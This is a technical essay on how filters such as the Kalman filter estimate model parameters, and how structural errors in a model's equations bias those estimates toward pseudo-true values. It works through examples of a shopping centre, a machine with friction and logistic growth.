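# Structural model error and parameter compensation in sequential calibration

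## How a filter calibrates a model, and what it takes for granted

Sequential calibration means estimating a model's parameters step by step as data arrive, rather than all at once from a complete record. It usually relies on a filter, an algorithm that updates its estimate of a system's hidden state, and often of the model's parameters, after each new observation. Filters are used to model the atmosphere, fish stocks and disease outbreaks. The calculations are sound if the model's equations are right. If the equations contain a structural error, which no choice of parameter values can remove, the parameter estimates tend to move away from their real-world values and offset part of the error, an effect called parameter compensation. The resulting model can fit the data well but still misrepresent causes and give poor forecasts.

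Rudolf Kalman published the best-known filter in 1960. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues, 2020) recounts how it allowed the Apollo mission to correct a spacecraft's path to the moon using inaccurate readings of its position. Apollo was a favourable case because the engineers knew both the laws of motion and the parameters. The ecologists who took up the method in the 1980s and 1990s had to estimate the parameters too.

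### The state-space model

A filter works on a state-space model, which consists of two equations:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}, θ) + w_t

y_t = h(x_t) + v_t

The first describes how the hidden state x changes from one time step to the next. The second describes how an observation y depends on that state. An example from Ward, Evans and Malleson (2016), in *Dynamic calibration of agent-based models using data assimilation*, gives the symbols a meaning. They wanted to know how many people were in the centre of Leeds at a given moment, and they began with a toy version: a box that people enter at an average rate α and that each person inside leaves at an average rate β. Let the box be a shopping centre, with 50 arrivals an hour and a quarter of those present leaving each hour. In hourly steps (a coarser clock than the continuous one Ward and colleagues used) the first equation becomes

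x_t = x_{t−1} + α − βx_{t−1} + w_t = 0.75x_{t−1} + 50 + w_t

The state x_t is the number of people inside at hour t, which nobody knows exactly. The parameters θ are α and β, and the function f turns last hour's crowd into this hour's. The process noise w_t is the random part of arrivals and departures. A camera supplies the head count y_t. The function h converts the true state into the count a perfect camera would show, which here is just x_t, and the observation noise v_t is the camera's miscounting. Without noise, the model settles at α/β, or 200 people.

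The filter also needs the variances of the process noise (Q) and the observation noise (R). The standard version assumes that both noises are Gaussian with zero mean and independent from one step to the next.

### One cycle of prediction and update

Suppose the current estimate is 160 people with a variance of 64 (a standard deviation of 8). Let Q be 64 and R be 25.

The prediction step applies the model to the estimate, which gives 0.75 × 160 + 50 = 170. The variance becomes 0.75² × 64 + 64 = 100. The first term is the old uncertainty, which shrinks because a quarter of any unnoticed surplus goes home. The second is the uncertainty that process noise adds.

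Now the camera shows 180. The difference between observation and forecast, here 10, is the innovation. The update step moves the estimate by a fraction of it, and that fraction is the Kalman gain:

K = forecast variance / (forecast variance + R) = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

The new estimate is 170 + 0.8 × 10 = 178, and the new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 100 = 20. The next cycle starts from 178.

The gain is a weight between 0 and 1. With a poor camera, say R = 400, it would drop to 0.2 and the estimate would move only to 172. With a near-perfect camera, it would approach 1 and the forecast would have little effect on the estimate. The weight depends on the variances the user supplied. The variance calculation does not use the camera's reading. If the camera had shown 280, almost ten standard deviations from the forecast, the estimate would have jumped to 258 and the variance would still be 20.

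Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues (2018) show how much this matters with a small simulation in *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error*. They generated a slowly varying series with Q and R both equal to 1 and reconstructed it with a Kalman smoother, a relative of the filter that also uses later observations. With the correct variances, the 95% intervals contained the truth 95% of the time. They then set both variances to a tenth of their true values, which left the ratio between Q and R unchanged. The estimates were therefore just as accurate, but the intervals contained the truth only 36% of the time. Accurate estimates are not evidence that the stated uncertainty is right, even when the model's equations are correct.

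### Ensembles and particles

The original Kalman filter requires linear equations. The ensemble Kalman filter avoids this requirement by running many copies of the model forward, each with its own random draws, and taking the spread of the copies as the forecast variance. When an observation arrives, the algorithm uses the gain to shift every copy towards it, as if the copies had come from a Gaussian distribution. Ward and colleagues tried this on the box model with 100 copies and simulated data. The typical error of the updated estimates was 3.4 people, compared with 3.8 for the raw noisy counts and 13.3 for always guessing the long-run average. The improvement over the raw counts was modest, even though the same model had produced the data, which, as they point out, never happens with real observations.

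A particle filter also runs many copies, called particles, but leaves each one where the model put it. It weights each particle by how probable the new observation would be if that particle were the truth, then draws a fresh set with replacement in proportion to the weights. Particles that match the data are duplicated and the rest drop out. The method needs no Gaussian assumption, but in a model with many state variables almost all the weight can land on a few particles. *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (Golightly, Heaps and colleagues, 2025) cites an example in which keeping the likelihood estimate equally steady requires the number of copies to grow in proportion to the number of variables for the ensemble filter, and exponentially for the particle filter.

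### Estimating parameters along with the state

So far we have assumed that α and β are known. If their values are wrong, correcting only the state helps briefly, because the model still makes each new forecast with the wrong parameters. *Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (2026) shows this in a simulated epidemic whose model started with wrong parameter values. Forecasts stayed accurate after the data stopped if the filter had corrected both the parameters and the state, but not if it had corrected only the state.

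The standard way to do this is state augmentation. The modeller appends the parameters to the state vector, and the filter estimates them like any other unobserved variable. The camera does not measure the arrival rate α, but if copies of the model with a high α also tend to forecast a large crowd, then a crowd larger than forecast is evidence for a high α. The filter uses this covariance between parameter and state to correct the parameter. In the words of *Two-state filtering for joint state-parameter estimation* (2014), the covariance "linearly regresses" the correction of the state onto the parameter.

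Suppose the arrival rate α is uncertain, with mean 50 and variance 25, and everything else is as before. The forecast is still 170, but its variance rises to 36 + 25 + 64 = 125 because it now includes uncertainty about arrivals. The covariance between α and the forecast crowd is 25. The gain for the crowd is 125/150, or 0.83, and the gain for α is 25/150, or 0.17. When the camera shows 180, the innovation of 10 raises the crowd estimate to 178.3 and the estimate of α to 51.7. The variance of α falls from 25 to 20.8.

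Every user of the method has to make a choice about that last number. One option is to hold the parameter constant between observations. Its variance then only shrinks, as Sawada and Duc (2023) point out in *An efficient and robust estimation of spatio-temporally distributed parameters in dynamic models*, and after enough updates new data barely change the estimate. Particle filters have a cruder version of the same problem. The algorithm draws all its candidate parameter values at the start, and, according to *The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013), resampling eventually removes every set of values except one, which is very unlikely to be correct.

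The other option is to let the parameter drift as a random walk, θ_t = θ_{t−1} + ε_t, where ε_t is a small random step. This keeps the variance from collapsing. It also lets the estimate follow a parameter that changes, provided the change is slow, as *Inference in epidemiological agent-based models using ensemble-based data assimilation* (2021) notes. However, the modeller must also choose the size of the step. *An approach to periodic, time-varying parameter estimation using nonlinear filtering* (2017) warns that the filter can lose track of the system if the spread of its copies becomes too small or too large. And if the true parameter is constant, the artificial drift biases the estimate by an amount that *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (2014) calls difficult to quantify. A common compromise, which Golightly and colleagues describe, is to pull each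 copy's parameter slightly towards the average before adding the random step, so that the overall spread does not grow.

Holding α constant means assuming that arrivals are the same on a wet Monday as on a Saturday before Christmas, while letting it drift allows them to vary for reasons the model does not contain. If the estimate then climbs from 50 to 70, the filter's output looks the same whether more people are arriving or something else in the equations is wrong and α is the only part free to change.

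### Four sources of error

The forecast for the shopping centre can be wrong in four ways, and they behave differently. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for a swinging pendulum, with process noise as a fifth source.

The initial state may be wrong. If the filter starts from 160 people when 220 are inside, the error of 60 falls to 45 after an hour and to less than 4 after ten hours, even without a camera, because the uncounted people leave. Camera data reduce the error faster.

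A parameter value may be wrong. If 60 people arrive each hour but the model's arrival rate is 50, the centre fills to 240 people while the uncorrected model settles at 200. This error does not fade, because the wrong value affects every step in the same direction. A filter can still use data to remove it through state augmentation.

The observation may be noisy. The camera misses some people and counts others twice. R describes how large these errors tend to be, and over many hours they largely cancel.

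Finally, the equations may be wrong. Suppose people dislike crowds, so the share leaving each hour rises with the number present: 12.5% when 100 people are inside, 25% at 200 and 37.5% at 300. With 50 arrivals an hour, the crowd then grows by 37.5 people an hour at 100, holds steady at 200 and shrinks by 62.5 an hour at 300. The model's hourly change, α − βx, is a straight line in x, and no straight line passes through all three points. The line with α = 87.5 and β = 0.5 passes through the points for 100 and 300 people. A modeller with data only from those two crowd sizes would find a perfect fit and report 87.5 arrivals an hour, when the real figure is 50. At 200 people, that model would predict that the crowd shrinks, when it is in fact stable.

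This is structural error as *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) defines it for climate models, a mismatch with observations that varying the parameters alone cannot eliminate. The paper describes two signs of it. The model may be unable to match an observation at any parameter setting, or different observations may favour different settings, so that a better match to temperature, for instance, makes rainfall less accurate. In the shopping centre, the second sign is visible only with data at all three levels of crowding.

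A wrong curve is one kind of structural error. Sale and colleagues also list missing state variables (a concert next door), the wrong type of dynamics (a closing time, when the model's rules don't change over time) and a wrong observation model (a camera that counts passers-by, when the model assumes it counts people inside). The choice of crowding curve arises in practice. Auger-Méthé and colleagues discuss models of North American duck populations in which growth slows with either the number of ducks or its logarithm. The logarithmic rule can be rewritten as a linear model, which a Kalman filter can handle, and they suspect that this convenience helped it spread.

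A standard filter accounts for the first three errors. The starting variance covers the initial state, the augmented vector covers the parameters, and R covers the observations. The filter makes no allowance for error in the function f. Every prediction step applies f as given, and every variance the filter computes is conditional on f.

Tandeo and colleagues describe the process noise term, Q, as representing a model's deficiencies, including missing physics. But the standard filter requires this noise to average zero and to be independent from hour to hour, and the error in the example meets neither condition. Whenever about 200 people are inside, the fitted model is 12.5 too low for the next hour. Harlim (2015), in *Model error in data assimilation*, argues more generally that treating model error as unbiased noise ignores the bias it brings to forecasts and its correlation with the state.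 Later methods try to account for both, with mixed success.

More data of the same kind do not settle the matter either. Sale and colleagues hold that the question of the right model "cannot be answered from inside any single model". This is slightly too strong if it means that data do not help at all, since counts at every level of crowding would show that the straight line does not fit the curve. But the counts would not show which model should replace it, and a filter confined to straight lines would keep fitting one. Its β would converge to a number, called a pseudo-true value, even though there is no constant departure rate for it to match. The harm also tends to appear late, because errors in the starting state often dominate short forecasts, while errors in parameters and structure dominate long ones. A model can therefore predict the next hour well and the next month badly.

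This matters more for models of society, including those of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation. *The politics of physicists social models* (2019) argues that physical models draw reliable equations from conservation laws, which social systems lack. *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems* (2010) adds that the rules of interaction in a society may change over time. Observations are also scarcer than in physics. A wrong equation is therefore more likely at the outset and harder to catch afterwards.

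## The value a wrong model converges to

A pseudo-true value is the parameter value at which a wrong model comes closest to the process that generates the data. The value β converges to in the shopping centre is an example. In simple cases, one can calculate the pseudo-true value in advance and see how far it is from the true value.

### What "closest" means

Statisticians measure closeness here with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let g be the true probability distribution of an observation X, and f_θ the model's distribution when its parameter is θ. The divergence is

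D(g, f_θ) = E_g[log g(X) − log f_θ(X)]

The pseudo-true value θ* is the θ that minimizes the average, over many observations drawn from reality, of the log probability under the true distribution minus the log probability under the model. This average is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the model allows only two rates, 60% and 99%. The pseudo-true value is 60%, because its divergence from the true distribution is 0.09, against 0.43 for 99%. Although 99% is numerically slightly closer to 80%, it makes tails almost impossible, and a fifth of the tosses are tails.

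Because log g(X) does not depend on θ, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising E_g[log f_θ(X)] (shown in a set of Stanford lecture notes). Maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the θ that makes the observed data most probable, maximises the sample average of log f_θ(X). As data accumulate, the sample average approaches the true average and the estimate approaches θ*. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982), the classic treatment, adds that this limit may or may not equal the real value of a parameter of interest.

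A model with a structural error can still converge to the true value of some parameters. Chernoyarov, Kutoyants and Trifonov (2015), in *On Misspecifications in Regularity and Properties of Estimators*, consider a signal that rises steadily and crosses zero at an unknown time. The statistician wrongly models it as a switch that jumps from −1 to +1 at that time. The estimated time still converges to the real one as the noise shrinks, though more slowly than if the signal really were a switch.

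### Why the posterior narrows anyway

A Bayesian filter computes a posterior, the probabilities of the different parameter values given the data so far. The posterior generally narrows even when the model is wrong, so its width is not a reliable warning of model error.

In the coin example, suppose 60% and 99% start with equal probability. After 20 tosses with 16 heads, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 850 to 1 in favour of 60%. After 100 tosses with 80 heads, the odds exceed 400 trillion to 1. Both values are wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares the candidates, and their probabilities must add up to one, so evidence against 99% raises the probability of 60%. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) established the general result that the posterior ends up confined to the values with the smallest divergence. The textbook-style *Information and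 Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains this result with a similar two-candidate example.

For a parameter that can take any value in a range, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the shape of the posterior. With n independent observations and a reasonably smooth model, it approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance

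1 / (nV)

where V is the curvature of the divergence at its minimum. (Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the smoothness conditions for models whose log-likelihood is concave.) V measures how quickly the fit gets worse as θ moves away from θ*. How good the fit is at θ* does not appear in the formula as a separate term. A model that is badly wrong everywhere but clearly least wrong at one value will give a narrow posterior, and four times as much data will halve its width.

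The posterior may not converge if several values tie for the smallest divergence. Berk noted that such ties can occur and gave an example in which the posterior never settles. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) contains a simple case, in which the coin is fair and the model allows two heads rates that are equally far off, say 75% and 25%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three and each tail divides them by three, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 100 tosses there is a 62% chance that heads and tails differ by at least six, in which case the posterior gives one of the two values more than 99.8%. If the tosses continue for long enough, the posterior will come arbitrarily close to certainty about 75%, then about 25%, and will keep alternating forever. A near-tie can look much the same for a long time before the posterior settles on the slightly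 better value, and seeing the posterior at only one moment would not reveal either pattern.

### Models with a hidden state

These results assume independent observations, and hourly head counts in a shopping centre are not independent. Douc and Moulines (2012), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Misspecified Hidden Markov Models*, extended the convergence result to a broad class of models with hidden states, including the linear Gaussian model behind the Kalman filter. It helps to write the log-likelihood as a sum over time:

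log p_θ(y_1, …, y_n) = Σ log p_θ(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Each term in the log-likelihood is the log-probability that the model assigned to an observation just before it arrived. In a Kalman filter, this depends only on the innovation and its forecast variance. The pseudo-true value therefore gives the best one-step forecasts on average. For hourly data, these are forecasts for the next hour, and the same value may not be best for forecasting the next month.

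The theorem concerns maximum likelihood, but a filter that holds θ constant and computes its posterior exactly uses the same likelihood, so it should approach the same value. The theorem also requires the data to be stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that their statistical properties don't change over time and that one long record is enough to estimate them. Data from an epidemic or from an economy in the middle of a transformation don't meet this condition, so there may be no fixed value to converge to.

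### The posterior variance and the real sampling variance

A narrow posterior could still be an accurate statement of how well the data locate θ*, whatever θ* means. Often it isn't even that. Imagine collecting a fresh dataset many times and estimating θ from each. The estimates scatter around θ* with a variance of approximately

V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

This is the sandwich formula, so called because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. J is the variance of the score, the derivative of one observation's log-probability with respect to θ. If the model is correct, J equals V and the formula reduces to the posterior variance, 1/(nV). J and V generally differ when the model is wrong.

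Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model in which observations are normal with unknown mean and variance 1. Suppose the real variance is 4. The estimate still converges to the true mean, but V is 1 and J is 4. With 100 observations, the posterior standard deviation is 0.1, while the actual standard deviation of the estimates is 0.2. A 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only 67% of the time. If the real variance were below 1, the interval would be too wide.

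The differences can be large in real data. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, ran a linear regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. For the share of industrial property, the sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the usual one, enough to turn an apparently strong effect (a t-value of 2.8) into a weak one (1.5). For median income, it was 0.58 times the usual one. They also show that when the true relationship is curved, the fitted line varies between random samples even without measurement noise, because the inputs in each sample fall on different parts of the curve.

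In time series, a wrong model's scores at different times can be correlated, unlike those of a correct model, because a model that forecasts too low this hour may well do so again the next. *Estimation and Inference for Latent Markov Models by Fourier Recursions* (Huang, Li and Yao, 2026) treats this case. J must then include the covariances between scores at different times. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, J triples and the real standard deviation is 1.7 times what it would be without the correlation, an increase the posterior variance does not reflect.

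Researchers can estimate the sandwich variance from data, and *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) develops standard errors for Bayesian estimates that remain valid when the model is wrong. But these methods correct only the width of the interval. It is still an interval for θ*, and it shrinks to a point as the amount of data grows.

### The simple machine

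How far can θ* be from the real value? The statistician Tony O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, answers this for a case small enough to solve by hand. A machine turns effort x into work. At low effort it produces 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction and other losses grow with effort, so the work it really produces is

0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The model leaves out friction. It says that work is βx, plus measurement noise. The real value of β is 0.65, the slope of the true curve at zero effort. O'Hagan fitted the model to simulated measurements spread evenly over three ranges of effort, with these results (posterior standard deviations in parentheses):

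| Range of effort | 11 points | 31 points | 91 points | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.529 (0.011) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

In the middle row, the estimate barely moves as data accumulate, but its standard deviation falls from 0.029 to 0.012, so the real value goes from three standard deviations away to more than six. In the top row, the estimate from 31 points is almost exactly right, by luck, and the estimate from 91 points is worse.

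The limits follow from the definition of θ*. With normal noise of constant size, minimising the divergence means minimising the average squared gap between the line and the true curve. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β* = ∫ x · [0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)] dx / ∫ x² dx

The integral in the numerator is 0.65 times the change in 10x² − 400x + 8000 ln(1 + 0.05x) as effort x goes from 0.1 to 4, which is 0.65 × 18.572 = 12.072. The denominator is (4³ − 0.1³)/3 = 21.333. The ratio is 0.566, which agrees with O'Hagan's 0.565 up to rounding.

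The formula also explains why β* is too low. The machine's actual output per unit of effort is 0.65/(1 + 0.05x), which falls from 0.647 at an effort of 0.1 to 0.542 at an effort of 4. β* is an average of these ratios weighted by x², so it depends most on the high-effort points, where friction matters most. Because the model has no friction term, the fit lowers β to compensate.

This would be hard to notice from the fit. Between 0.1 and 4, the best line stays within 0.1 of the true curve, while the standard deviations in the table imply measurement noise of roughly 0.25. O'Hagan remarks that revealing the curvature takes a lot of data even in this simple example.

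More precise measurements would expose the misfit sooner, but they would also make the posterior narrower. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* deals with this problem in atomistic simulation, where the data contain almost no noise and misspecification is the main source of uncertainty. The paper argues that the parameter distribution must be wide enough to cover every data point. For the machine, this would mean a spread from about 0.54 to 0.65, whatever the number of measurements. (O'Hagan's own remedy, an explicit discrepancy term, also widens the posterior.)

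### The answer depends on where the data lie

The machine and the model are the same in all three rows of the table, but the estimate converges to a different number in each. Buja and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear regression, the best-fitting slope depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is curved. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines misspecification by this dependence.

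Two research groups can therefore use the same model, make no mistakes and still report incompatible estimates, because one worked at higher efforts. Buja and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between studies in meta-analyses. They also point out that a model looks better over a narrow range, where almost any curve is nearly straight. So the group with the best fit may simply have the least varied data.

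The shopping centre shows the same effect in a model that evolves over time. A line through the true hourly changes at crowds of 100 and 200 implies 75 arrivals an hour, and a line through those at 200 and 300 implies 125, but the real figure is always 50. A modeller can choose the efforts at which to test a machine, but a filter's data contain whatever crowd sizes occur in the shopping centre. If the centre gradually gets busier, the best-fitting value changes too, although nothing about the shoppers has changed.

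### Does it matter if the parameter is wrong?

Whether it matters that an estimate differs from the parameter's true value depends on what the parameter is for. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, which have a real value that someone wants to know, from tuning parameters, which modellers adjust until the model fits. Nobody asks for the true value of a tuning parameter, so it doesn't matter if the estimate differs from it. The efficiency of the machine and the number of people who walk into a shopping centre each hour are both physical parameters.

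Some parameters have no clear real value. In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium does. The model is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), where θ₁ is the heating rate and θ₂ is the cooling rate. The heating rate has a clear real value, the initial slope of the temperature curve. But the real cooling is not exponential, so there is no single cooling rate, and O'Hagan has to choose a point on the curve at which to define one. The departure rate β in the shopping centre has the same problem.

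The usual defence of pseudo-true values is that prediction doesn't require real ones, and within limits this is right. At an effort of 4, the machine's true output is 2.17. The model without friction predicts 2.26 with the fitted β of 0.566, and 2.60 with the real β of 0.65. The wrong β is therefore the better choice for anyone who has to use this model and will run the machine only at the efforts in the data. However, the fit's stated precision is unreliable. At an effort of 1.5, the fit to 91 points predicts an average output of 0.857 with a standard deviation of 0.018, but the true figure is 0.907, almost three standard deviations higher.

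*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems with a correct model, maximum likelihood remains the best method even if the inputs at prediction time are distributed differently from those in the data. With a wrong model, it can help to give more weight to the data points that resemble the new conditions, but this requires some data from those conditions. Someone who has tested the machine only up to an effort of 4 has no data to reweight for predictions at an effort of 6.

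At an effort of 6, the fit to 91 points predicts 3.43, with a standard deviation of 0.07, while the true output is 3.00. At an effort of 20, it predicts 11.4, while the true output is 6.5. The real β does worse at these higher efforts, predicting 3.90 and 13.0, although O'Hagan gives better extrapolation as one reason for wanting to learn physical parameters. The real β does better when extrapolating to lower efforts. With data from efforts of 2 to 6, the prediction at 0.5 is 17% too low using the fitted value and only 2.5% too high using the real one. At high effort, the real value is useful only with a description of friction, which the model lacks.

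The defence also assumes that nobody alters the machine. Suppose a mechanic halves the friction, from 0.05 to 0.025 in the true formula. Output at an effort of 4 rises by 9%. The fitted model predicts no change because it has no term for friction, and its β was right only for the original friction.

Filters mostly extrapolate in time, as in the example of the heated object. The real temperature peaks at 12.2 after 2.2 units of time. Fitted to 91 measurements from the first unit of time, the model predicts a peak of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.55, after 5.0 units. Extending the measurements to time 4, well past the peak, brings the estimated peak temperature to 11.85. This is much closer, but the standard deviation is also much smaller, so the estimate is still four standard deviations from the real value. The longer record also makes the estimate of the heating rate worse, moving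 it from 10.6 to 12.8 when the real value is 10.

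## How parameters absorb structural error, update by update

When a model's equations are wrong, its parameter estimate reaches the pseudo-true value through ordinary filter updates. At each update, the filter treats an innovation caused by the wrong equations as if it were information about the parameters.

### Innovations that keep the same sign

In the shopping centre where people dislike crowds, fifty people really arrive each hour, and the share leaving is x/800, where x is the number of people inside. That share is 25% when 200 people are inside, but the model fixes it at 25% for any crowd size. The filter estimates the arrival rate α along with the crowd size, using the same variances as before. One morning there are 100 people inside and both estimates are exactly right. We assume there is no random noise, to isolate the structural error.

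The model forecasts 0.75 × 100 + 50 = 125 people for the next hour. But only 12.5% of the crowd leaves, so the camera shows 137.5. The filter adds 83% of the innovation to its crowd estimate and 17% to α. The next three hours go the same way:

| Hour | Forecast | Camera | Innovation | Crowd estimate after update | α after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125.0 | 137.5 | 12.5 | 135.4 | 52.1 |
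| 2 | 153.6 | 163.9 | 10.2 | 161.9 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 175.4 | 180.3 | 4.9 | 179.3 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 189.3 | 189.7 | 0.4 | 189.6 | 54.8 |

By the fourth hour the forecast is almost perfect and α is 10% too high. In the fifth hour the innovation turns negative and α starts to fall again, because the crowd is now close to 200, where the model with α = 50 is right.

If the equations were correct, innovations would fall on both sides of zero and their effects on α would mostly cancel, but here the error has the same sign for as long as the crowd is well below 200. The filter divides up each innovation using covariances it computes from the model. In the model, a crowd larger than forecast can result only from noise, a wrong crowd estimate or a high α, not from an unusually low departure rate. Corrections to the crowd fade as the model runs on, while a correction to α stays until a later innovation reverses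 it, so α accumulates the error.

How much structural error α accumulates depends on α's variance. Here the filter treats α as constant, so the variance falls from 25 to about 11 in four updates and each new innovation moves α less. If α drifts as a random walk instead, it keeps following the structural error as that error changes. Sawada and Duc deliberately let parameters vary over space and time to represent the model's systematic errors. This is reasonable if the goal is a good short-term forecast, but the resulting values no longer estimate the quantities the parameters are named after.

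### The size of the bias

When the model is close to linear in its parameters, the bias has a simple formula. Collect the data in a vector y and let h(θ) be the model's predictions of them. At the real parameter values θ₀,

y = h(θ₀) + d + v

where d is the structural error and v is noise with covariance R. Let G be the matrix of sensitivities, whose entries give the change in each prediction per unit change in each parameter. If the estimate differs from θ₀ by b, the predictions change by about Gb, and the residuals are d + v − Gb. Least squares picks the b that minimises

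(d + v − Gb)ᵀ R⁻¹ (d + v − Gb)

Setting the derivative to zero gives GᵀR⁻¹(d + v − Gb) = 0. Solving for b, and dropping v because it averages zero, leaves the average bias:

b = (GᵀR⁻¹G)⁻¹GᵀR⁻¹d

A Kalman filter that holds its parameters constant and starts with little information about them gives the same result. In that case, d contains the average innovations that would occur at θ₀, G contains the sensitivities of the one-step forecasts, and R contains the innovation variances. For O'Hagan's machine, where G is the effort and d is the work lost to friction, the formula gives a bias of −0.084, which is the difference between the fitted value of 0.566 and the true value of 0.65.

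A smaller example shows what happens to the fit. A counter at the door of the shopping centre records how many people have entered since opening. Fifty shoppers arrive each hour, but 14 staff also walk in at opening time and the model leaves them out. It says that the count after t hours is αt. After one, two and three hours the counter shows 64, 114 and 164. Here G = (1, 2, 3) and d = (14, 14, 14), and R cancels because every reading is equally precise. The bias is

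b = (14 + 28 + 42) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 84/14 = 6

The fitted α is therefore 56, which gives fitted values of 56, 112 and 168 and residuals of 8, 2 and −4. The fit splits the structural error d into two parts. The parameter absorbs the part that a change in α can imitate, Gb = (6, 12, 18), so that part leaves no residual. It makes up 86% of the structural error by sum of squares, and the residuals show only the rest.

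Suppose instead that six staff arrived every hour. Then d would be (6, 12, 18), the model would fit perfectly with α = 56, and we could not separate staff from shoppers however many door counts we collected. At the other extreme, an error that no change in α can reproduce, even partly, leaves the estimate unbiased and appears in full in the residuals. The errors that bias the parameters most are therefore the hardest to detect from the residuals.

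Astronomers use this formula to judge how accurate their predicted signals, called templates, need to be. *Systematic biases in parameter estimation on LISA binaries* (2025), which concerns a planned gravitational-wave detector in space, derives it following Cutler and Vallisneri. Their paper, *LISA detections of massive black hole inspirals* (2007), shows that a stronger signal reduces the error from noise but not the error from an inaccurate template. Template error therefore tends to limit accuracy for the closest and strongest sources, which would otherwise be the most informative. *Systematic bias in LISA ringdown analysis due to waveform inaccuracy* (2025) counts a template as accurate if it causes less error than the noise does, so the same template can be accurate enough for a faint source but not for a strong one.

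The formula also shows why assuming larger observation errors may not help. If the modeller multiplies R by ten, the factor cancels and the bias stays the same, although the reported variance is ten times larger. In a filter with an informative prior or a drifting parameter, a larger R does reduce the gain, which slows the absorption of structural error. Trusting some observations less than others does change the bias. Yang and colleagues propose a similar approach for climate models. Their method detects the variables with the worst structural error and excludes them from the calibration, because they argue that nearby variables with less error still carry much of the same information. In controlled experiments with an atmosphere model that had 34 adjustable parameters, tolerating the structural error instead of excluding those variables biased the parameter estimates towards compensating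 for it.

### Why some predictions suffer and others don't

The bias in α does not harm every prediction equally. Let g be the sensitivity of a prediction to the parameters, and let d_p be the structural error in that prediction, meaning how far the truth exceeds the model's answer at the real parameter values. The calibrated model's prediction is then too high by

gᵀb − d_p

In the door-count example, b is 6 and the results are as follows:

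| Prediction | Truth | With the real α (50) | With the fitted α (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door count after 2 hours | 114 | 100 | 112 |
| Door count after 10 hours | 514 | 500 | 560 |
| Shoppers arriving in the next hour | 50 | 50 | 56 |

Calibration removes most of the error in the first prediction, more than triples the size of the error in the second, and creates an error in the third. In the first prediction, the two terms nearly cancel (12 − 14). At ten hours, the sensitivity to α has grown fivefold and there are still 14 staff.

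*Error and uncertainty*, a documentation page for PEST, calibration software that groundwater modellers use, describes the same two terms. A defect biases predictions both directly and through the parameters that compensate for it. If a prediction depends on the same combinations of parameters and defects as the historical data, a model that reproduces the past will also predict it well, even with wrong parameter values, but calibration can make other predictions worse.

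White, Doherty and Hughes (2014), in *Quantifying the predictive consequences of model error with linear subspace analysis*, developed a way to calculate these effects for models with many parameters. They tested it on a synthetic model of connected surface water and groundwater, with thousands of parameters, and found that the bias was specific to each prediction and often invisible to the modeller. Its size depended partly on how many parameters the calibration adjusted, how the modeller processed the observations and how closely the model had to fit them, so a closer fit is not always an improvement. According to PEST's documentation, overfitting can begin while the misfit is still larger than measurement noise alone would justify.

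In *Overcoming Model Simplifications When Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty*, Mathews and Vial (2017) studied how this affects the reported uncertainty by comparing a simplified linear model with a detailed reference model that stood in for reality. The details that the simplified model omits can affect both the data and the prediction, and standard Bayesian calibration ignores both effects. Mathews and Vial prove that if the omitted details vary independently of the simplified model's parameters, this calibration underestimates the uncertainty of the prediction unless the two effects cancel exactly, which they consider unlikely in practice.

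Compensation can also be useful. Mathews and Vial show that a simplified model can reproduce a detailed reference model's predictions and uncertainty exactly if it has enough free parameters and a suitably adjusted prior. The parameters still play surrogate roles, but the adjusted prior accounts for this. However, calculating that prior requires the detailed model and a decision about which predictions matter.

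### Exponential growth fitted to a logistic curve

A drifting parameter takes compensation further, because the filter can choose a new value at every step. Suppose a quantity x, such as the share of firms using a new technology, follows logistic growth with a rate of 0.3 and a ceiling of 1:

x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.3x_t(1 − x_t)

The model leaves out the ceiling. It says x_{t+1} = (1 + r_t)x_t, where the rate r_t drifts as a random walk.

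At x = 0.2, real growth is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% per step. The bias formula gives the same rate. The structural error is −0.3x² and the sensitivity of the next value to r is x, so the bias is −0.3x. At x = 0.2 this is −0.06, which lowers the rate from 0.3 to 0.24. With one observation and one adjustable rate at each step, the rate can compensate completely for any structural error.

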